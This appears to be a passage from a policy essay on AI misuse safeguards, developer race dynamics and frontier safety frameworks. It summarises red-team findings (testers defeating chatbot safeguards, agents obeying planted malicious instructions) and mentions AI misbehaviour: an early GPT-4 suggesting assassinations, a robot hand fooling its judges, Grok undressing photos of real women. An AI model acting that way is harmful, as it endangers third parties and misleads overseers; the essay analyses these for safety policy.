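The safeguards reacted every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the testers got past them with common techniques. An attacker as persistent as these testers would not have needed to switch to another model, so the audit is evidence that the safeguards failed, not that they drove attackers to other models.

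However, real attackers might be less persistent. An auditor whose account is suspended can try again, while a terrorist has to wonder whether the company has called the police. GAO also published only one test per chatbot, which shows that each could fail but not how often.

GAO found that the chatbots assembled existing information into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. It did not compare its testers with a group working without AI, so it judged the time saved rather than measuring it. If that judgement is roughly right, a safeguard that held would have made an attacker's work slower and less convenient, but would not have kept the information from them.

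Attackers who have a plan must still carry it out. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. A pre-mortem assumes that something has gone wrong and works backwards to the causes. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack.

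Including distributors and governments helps in thinking about displacement, because whether a blocked attacker finds another model depends on what other people have made available. A successful attack after a refusal would therefore not show that the refusal was the mistake. Falsifiable predictions also make it harder for people to claim afterwards that the attack confirmed what they already believed.

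### How much effort safeguards demand

GAO's result fits the findings of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported that its experts had eventually defeated the safeguards of every system they tested, though the effort required had risen sharply. For biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes to find a widely effective method against one model, but more than 7 hours, about forty times as long, against another released six months later. The institute also found large differences between companies and between kinds of misuse, so the increase does not apply to every model.

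Seven hours of expert time would probably defeat most amateurs. It would hardly trouble a government laboratory.

The effort of switching models also limits how much a stronger safeguard can achieve. Suppose defeating a safeguard takes seven hours, but finding and installing a downloadable model with its safeguards removed takes one. A sensible attacker who thinks the two models are equally good will switch. Making the safeguard twice as strong would then prevent no additional harm, because the attacker would switch even without the change. If the downloadable model is much worse, the attacker might still try to defeat the safeguard, so the extra strength matters.

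### How much help the models give

Safeguards can only prevent harm that a model would otherwise have made possible. Researchers measure how much a model helps, known as uplift, by giving one group access to the model and a comparison group only the internet, then setting both the same task. The best-known results in biology differ widely, mainly because the studies set different tasks.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked participants to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. The groups were small. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to the model and described this as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model gave dangerous help.

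*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also tested people at a computer. Novices with access to leading models answered biology problems about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. Nearly 90% of the novices with models said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. These participants were not skilled attackers, though they also had no reason to be afraid of asking.

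The difference was much smaller in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with AI models or with only the internet. The novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the model group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A further analysis estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

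In mid-2025, then, a lack of laboratory skill was probably a greater obstacle for novices than a lack of information. If a model barely raises a novice's chance of making a virus, its safeguards prevent few attacks, whether or not the novices they block turn to another source. The trial cannot establish whether this is still true in late 2026, because models have improved so much. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models.

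### What car thieves do

The evidence on displacement is better for ordinary crime, because police count offences and researchers can compare places with and without a precaution. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. It found signs of displacement in 26% of the 574 observations in these evaluations. In 27% it found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure did not cover. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was generally smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

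These percentages measure how often researchers saw any displacement, not the share of blocked criminals who switched. Researchers can also miss crimes that move to a place or type they did not examine. Still, the review is evidence against the assumption that every blocked criminal finds another target. Many crimes depend on an easy opportunity, and some people stop when it disappears.

Whether a safeguard helps or harms unprotected people depends partly on whether criminals can see it. A thief who notices a steering lock can move on to the next car, so the lock works partly by shifting the risk of theft to other cars. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had Lojack, so they had to treat every car as if it might have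 one, and car theft fell sharply in cities where Lojack became available.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three trackers in the large cities prevented about one theft a year, and they found no appreciable rise in other crimes. Most of the benefit went to other car owners. People who bought a tracker received less than a tenth of it, so too few people buy one.

Engine immobilisers, which prevent a car from starting without the right key, shifted some theft to older cars but appear to have reduced it overall. The European Union required them in all new cars from 1998, so a thief could guess from a car's age whether it had one. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The Engine Immobiliser*, used Dutch records to compare thefts of cars built before and after the rule. After subtracting the thefts that shifted to older cars, they estimated that the devices cut car theft by roughly half between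 1995 and 2008, at a cost of about €1,500 for each theft prevented.

A chatbot's refusal resembles the steering lock. The attacker sees it immediately and can try another model, which increases the risk to people who depend on that second model's safeguards. Account monitoring is more like the hidden tracker, because an attacker can't know which requests will lead to an investigation or which companies share what they find. If this makes attackers wary of every online AI service, even a careless company's customers and their potential victims gain some protection. But monitoring won't deter attackers from using a model on their own computer, where they know nobody is watching.

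The comparison with cars has other limits. An attacker can open another chatbot in a minute, whereas a car thief has to find another suitable car nearby. Many car thieves are opportunists, but several of the groups in the threat reports had paid staff and orders to continue. Halving the number of successes also helps far more against car theft than against a weapon for which one success is enough.

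Cars without immobilisers become scarcer each year as owners scrap old ones, so thieves gradually run out of easy targets. Copies of an unprotected AI model don't wear out, and developers keep releasing more capable unprotected models. Van Ours and Vollaard could also measure displacement because insurers and police recorded thefts of both protected and unprotected cars. AI companies record attempts only on their own services, so they have no record of what an attacker does after moving to a downloaded model.

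## Why do developers leave safety measures out?

Companies are tempted to free ride on safety because they pay for it and other people get most of the benefit. A filter on an image-editing tool, for example, protects the women in the pictures, who are usually neither the tool's makers nor its customers. Anyone who expects developers to protect strangers therefore has to explain what the developers would gain.

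### What safety costs and who benefits

Safety measures can cost money, delay a release or make a product less useful. Testing a model before release takes staff and computing power that could have gone into the next one, and gives rivals time to release first. A filter that blocks dangerous biology also blocks some students and vaccine researchers, who may take their subscriptions elsewhere. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests expressing all these drawbacks as lost speed. A measure might then set the company back as much as slowing all its work by 20%. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the term "safety tax". In its model, each developer splits its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps it beat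 its rivals.

Developers willingly use some safety techniques because a model that does what they intend is a better product. Guest and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Researchers have used the method to make models refuse harmful requests and also to make them better at summarising text, so a company that cared only about selling summaries would still have wanted it.

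An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows that a model can be helpful to its user while endangering other people. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible and only later trained it to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the early version suggested assassinating leading people in the field and gave names and reasons. It followed its user's wishes more faithfully than the version OpenAI released. The later training mainly protected people who weren't using the product, though it presumably also saved OpenAI from a scandal.

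Guest and colleagues expect companies to neglect work that mainly protects strangers. Companies soon see an increase in usefulness in test scores and customers' comments, but a fall in the risk of a rare catastrophe is very hard to see. Competition also discourages safety work, because a company that spends on it may fall behind one that does not.

### A race with two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this competitive pressure into a simple mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and the race works like this:

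1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first and wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Cutting safety adds at most 1 to a team's score, so a weak team can rarely win by taking risks when μ is large.

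Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and no disaster can happen, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54.

The other team has the same reason to cut its safety, so the two keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team that went down to 0.4 would again win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

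With *n* teams that know nobody's capability, the equilibrium level of safety is

*s* = μ / (*en*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

Teams take fewer precautions when there is more enmity between them, because losing hurts more. They also take fewer when there are more teams, because a team suffers from its own lack of precautions only if it wins, and each team wins less often when it has more rivals. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, using the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derived for three states of knowledge.

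| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and when everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry that the runner-up will cut safety to win. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up has to go down to about 0.2 to win, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting, but it would gain if the leader were any more careful. With a lead of only 0.02, the leader could choose a safety level of just 0.04 before undercutting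 became worthwhile.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. Leading developers now publish test scores, and outsiders rank their models every few weeks, so the last column is probably closest to today's situation.

Adding competitors can reduce the risk of disaster. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five. With these values, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. In most cases, though, the risk in the model is lower with fewer teams and less enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects, sharing discoveries and building trust.

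### When better safety methods lead to more risk

If racing makes developers cut safety, cheaper and better safety techniques may not fully solve the problem. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied two rival states that can use a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. They found that when the rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, work that makes those technologies safer does less good than expected and can even do harm, because people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. This effect is called risk compensation.

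Suppose a state can deploy a powerful system with a 20% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance, and will accept at most 10 extra percentage points of risk to get the powerful one. It chooses the weaker system. Then researchers reduce the powerful system's risk to 12%. The state switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 12%. The research makes the world safer than before only if it brings the powerful system's risk below 5%. But if the state had been reckless enough to use the powerful system from the start, the same research would have cut the risk from 20% to 12%.

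How often this happens is uncertain. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents an interactive version of a related model, developed with Trager and others. The group considers an overall increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because it depends on restrictive assumptions. The group is more concerned that companies will offset the benefit of a safety breakthrough by building riskier systems, leaving the world about as safe as before. By this reasoning, safety research helps most when developers are already going as fast as they can, since they have no extra risk left to take.

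In Stafford and colleagues' model, if the rivalry is moderate or the weaker state is far behind, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivalry is fierce and the weaker state is fairly close, it uses the technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a narrow lead forces the leader to cut safety. The two models describe different races, and neither gives a government good grounds for helping a lagging developer catch up or for holding it back.

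### What the race models leave out

Both models have a single prize, but AI companies keep selling products, so they also have to think about lawsuits, bad publicity and losing customers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades leading companies twice a year and is meant to use reputation to counter competitive pressure.

Liability can make a company pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. OpenAI and Google both face wrongful-death suits over users who killed themselves after chatbots allegedly encouraged or affirmed their self-harm. But a court can't make a company pay more than it owns, so liability is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed the company's assets. It is weaker still against an anonymous person who uploads an unprotected model.

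Customers pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that won't leak its clients' data or obey instructions a criminal hid in an email. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a virus. Some customers want fewer restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. So developers sometimes give up money for a principle, which the race models do not allow for.

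Outside pressure can also produce the wrong measures. Redwood Research points out that a company trying to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff will look for measures that do so with the least effort or expense, and these may not reduce risk the most. Knowledgeable employees who threaten to leave can ask for specific measures and check whether the company carries them out, but critics who know less may get measures that look impressive and do little to reduce risk.

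### The dangerous valley

A partly effective safety technique can do harm if it leads a developer to release a system they would otherwise have withheld. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. The valley lies between systems so dangerous that even a selfish developer won't release them and systems safe enough to benefit everyone. Releasing a system in the valley benefits the developer but harms society.

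Some invented figures show how a developer can gain from taking a much larger risk than would benefit society. A developer would make $10 billion by releasing a system, and the total benefit to society, including this profit, would be $20 billion. A catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, but the developer could lose only the $50 billion that the company is worth. On average, the developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, since 20% of $50 billion is $10 billion. Society gains only if the chance is below 2%, since 2% of $1 trillion is $20 billion.

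| Chance of catastrophe | Does the developer release it? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | No gain or loss |
| 10% | Yes | A loss of $80 billion |
| 1% | Yes | A gain of $10 billion |

A technique that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% leaves society an expected $80 billion worse off if it leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld. The remedy is to cut the risk further, to 1%, or to give the decision to someone who counts the full trillion-dollar loss. Guest and colleagues suggest a licensing body that could block a release. If the developer would have released the system at 30% anyway, the technique helps, because it reduces the expected loss from $280 billion to $80 billion. Partial safety techniques are therefore more worrying with cautious developers than with reckless ones.

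This reasoning assumes that the developer knows the risk. Guest and colleagues also describe a false sense of security problem, in which work on safety makes people believe a system is safer than it is. One cause is training that improves only how a system's behavior looks. In one experiment, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the human judges think it had succeeded. Safeguards against misuse can also create false confidence if nobody finds the jailbreaks before release.

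Techniques that work well on today's models but will fail on more capable ones can also give people false confidence. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could probably have used existing training methods to prevent much of its Bing chatbot's alarming public behavior in early 2023. They suggest that the world may have been better off because it didn't, since the chatbot did little damage and alerted many people to the problem. This argument depends on the failure being harmless. Finally, a company may do safety work mainly for show, which Guest and colleagues compare to greenwashing. Regulators and customers then find it harder to tell which developers deserve their trust.

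### What developers have promised

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twenty companies had promised to publish one under commitments that began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important developers of open-weight models, were not among the twenty.

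Having a framework does not commit a company to very much. All twelve companies' frameworks described safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for stopping a release and only eight for stopping development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure only what the companies promised, and a company might do more or less than that.

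The Future of Life Institute also tried to judge companies' conduct. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.AI | D− | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | D− |
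| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, but Z.AI and Alibaba scored better on current harms than Meta, which had one. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation, which suggests that a company can take precautions without voluntary promises. The three failing companies are from the United States, China and France, so the problem isn't confined to one country.

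The index has weaknesses. The experts chose their own weights, and much of the evidence comes from what companies publish, so a secretive company may look worse than it is. One indicator, whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, measures opinion more than safety. The large gap between the top three and the bottom three is more informative than the difference between neighbouring grades.

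### What tests of the models found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which act on a computer instead of only answering questions, and planted malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models.

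CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, which is a reason for some caution about its comparison, but a gap of 94% to 8% is too large for a choice of wording to explain. The second result matters to DeepSeek's own customers, because an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions may hand over their data. Self-interest should have led the company to fix at least that weakness. It may not have known how serious the weakness was, or may have thought customers cared more about price and ability.

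More recent comparisons still find large differences. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models did worst. Closed models differ too. The research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while it broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use. Lack of knowledge therefore can't be the main reason for the weaker safeguards, at least at companies as rich as Google and xAI.

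### Grok and the undressed photographs

Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photos of real women to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group defined "sexualised" broadly, but even a small fraction of that total would mean many victims.

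xAI had a published safety framework at the time. METR describes its two main subjects as malicious use, including chemical and cyber weapons, and loss of control over AI. A company can follow such a policy to the letter and still release a tool that humiliates people on a huge scale.

xAI's response also shows that it could have acted earlier. It first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but still let subscribers make abusive images. About a week later, with regulators in several countries investigating, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Union later banned AI tools for making such images. The abuse had harmed the women in the photographs from the first day, but xAI changed the product only when the scandal began to hurt the company.

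## What do leading developers do when a rival is less careful?

Some developers have decided in advance what they might do if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. The six include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have each handled the problem differently.

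### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to pausing development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the one narrow exception Anthropic made for other developers' behaviour. If a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

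In October 2024, Anthropic added a much broader clause in a footnote. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It could do this because it would be adding only a small amount of risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own share, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

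Anthropic's reason for relaxing safeguards changed along with the scope. In 2023 it would have loosened its rules to help prevent a catastrophe, but from 2024 it could do so on the grounds that its own contribution would barely raise the risk of one. The later reason is the substitution argument applied to a company's own policy, and it has the same weaknesses.

### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The company dropped the commitment to pause and the footnote that qualified it. It also separated its own plans, which don't depend on what other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry.

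Anthropic describes its difficulty as a collective action problem, in which people who each act sensibly on their own end up worse off than if they had acted together. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

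The table shows how far apart the plans and the recommendations are at three levels of capability.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it thinks every leading developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones, including filters and access controls | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
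| Replace the scarce experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | Make the same case for well-funded teams, which probably requires protecting the weights from theft by states |
| Automate AI research | Research better security, log all critical development work, test its models and publish the findings | Make the case even for users backed by leading states and for the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

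In the first row the two columns are nearly the same, and Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. In the last row Anthropic plans a programme of work, while its recommendation requires showing that the result is safe. The change therefore removed little of the protection in place in February 2026, but much more of what Anthropic had promised for later models.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons for the rewrite. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company had hoped that passing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies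 to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few people. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.

Some of the old promises may also have been impossible for one company to keep. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights from theft. RAND judged that nobody could yet meet its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

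### Three scenarios

An appendix to version 3.4 describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour would commit Anthropic to doing more. The first two concern only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | Anthropic's commitment |
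|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
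| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it works significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

A single careless rival can release Anthropic from both of its commitments to delay. Suppose four companies are about to build highly capable models, and three of them, including Anthropic, are careful. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the commitment to delay when it has one does not apply. The fourth company lacks strong safety measures, so the commitment to match the others does not apply either. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and in April 2026 it added a statement that it might do so in situations the appendix does not cover.

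Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, the report must describe those rivals' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. These rules make it harder to use a careless rival as an unstated excuse, but they set no limit on the risk.

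Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, point out that version 3.0 also reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements for future models and could lower them if rivals were lax. It now begins with weaker requirements and raises them if rivals are strict or far behind. This matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the initial requirements then stay in place. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

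### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first framework had no clause about competitors. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), added one in April 2025. It covers the case where another developer releases a model that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of danger, provided that it:

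1. rigorously confirms that the rival has done this;
2. judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. publicly acknowledges the change;
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

These terms are stricter than those Anthropic set for itself in 2024, though two of them require information that a rival may not provide. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, so companies can check such information when both are willing, but a company that neglects safeguards has less reason to invite inspection.

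Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use the clause. Before OpenAI releases a model above one of its capability thresholds, a group of its leaders assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how well other companies protect comparable models. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient in an ordinary release decision, and OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement only when it uses the clause.

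Competition affects the thresholds themselves less. For biological and chemical weapons, for instance, OpenAI assesses how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's new release cannot lower the result.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, after finding preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra had passed the highest threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the rewrite as already in progress. In the announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to bring safeguards for training and release together, but did not mention the competitor clause. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had passed the threshold, and still classified it under the Preparedness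 Framework.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. In it, OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It explains how it decides what is acceptable by referring to its own risk tiers and safety margins, without mentioning competitors. But OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious dangers, so both documents apply.

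### Google's dropped line

Google's first framework, from 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards either. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. According to Williams and colleagues, Google removed this line in September 2025 but kept the reasoning behind it. The September text states that certain measures would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

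The removal was an improvement, because a statement about effectiveness commits Google to less than a statement about what it will do. The remaining claim is still too strong for most misuse, since some blocked attackers give up or use a worse model. Google is more accurate elsewhere in the same passage, where it says that the social value of some measures falls significantly if other companies do not apply them.

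Google also reserves the right to lower its security against theft if a model is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. This is the most convincing use of the comparison, because a thief gains little by stealing weights if anyone can already download equally good ones. The argument is weaker if the other model is available only as a service, because stealing weights would then let the thief change them and run them unobserved.

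### Has anyone used a clause?

No company appears to have used such a clause to lower a safeguard. OpenAI would have to announce doing so, and its statements about Astra describe stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund confirm that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection when it adopted version 3.0. Other companies could lower a safeguard quietly without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's rewrite suggests that the clauses may matter less than they seem to, because a company that can change its own policy does not need an exception in it. Anthropic cited other developers' behaviour when it withdrew promises about future safeguards, and it did not have to show that any particular rival had passed a threshold. Its board must approve such changes in consultation with the trust, and the company must publish them, but no outsider can block them.

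### How standards could erode

Williams and colleagues see two ways these comparisons could wear down safety standards even if companies judged their rivals perfectly. One is a sudden race to the bottom. If a single company abandons its safeguards, every company with a competitor clause has a reason to relax its own, and competitive pressure encourages them to do so.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow this race but not prevent it. In the earlier example, three developers' safety efforts measure 9, 9 and 1. If the two careful developers promised only to stay above the careless one, both could drop to 2. They could not undercut each other any further, but the careless developer would have determined where they stopped. OpenAI's separate promise not to add meaningful risk might stop the decline much earlier if the company interpreted it strictly.

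The other danger is that risk grows gradually as several companies each relax a safeguard slightly and nobody adds up the increases. OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase, and Anthropic did not define a "small" one. If public announcements included an estimate of the added risk, a regulator or research group could keep a running total.

Meta's framework has a related weakness. It counts a model as critical only if some catastrophe would not occur without that model. If two companies released equally capable models, each could point out that the other's would have been enough to cause the catastrophe, so neither model would count as critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

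Developers also have selfish reasons not to use a competitor clause. Customers and the public may lose trust in a company that weakens its protections. The company could find it harder to defend itself in court, because introducing the safeguard showed that it had foreseen the danger.

### Would a lone pause do any good?

Anthropic defends version 3.0 on the grounds that a careful company protects society better by staying among the leaders than by stopping alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful company's model has an independent 2% chance. If the careful company stops, the total risk is 10%. If it continues without influencing the rival, the total is 11.8%. Continuing is safer only if the company's research, example and lobbying bring the rival's risk below about 8.2%, a cut of nearly a fifth.

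Nobody has measured how much a leading developer's safety practices influence its rivals, but there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later built comparable filters against biological weapons. But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by stopping work, so these examples are weak evidence about whether rivals would follow a pause. A company that makes money from frontier AI also has a financial interest in believing that its presence at the frontier makes everyone safer.

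Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will treat version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as permission to weaken their own, without copying its new reports. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act. A report in which a company admits to high risk but releases the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

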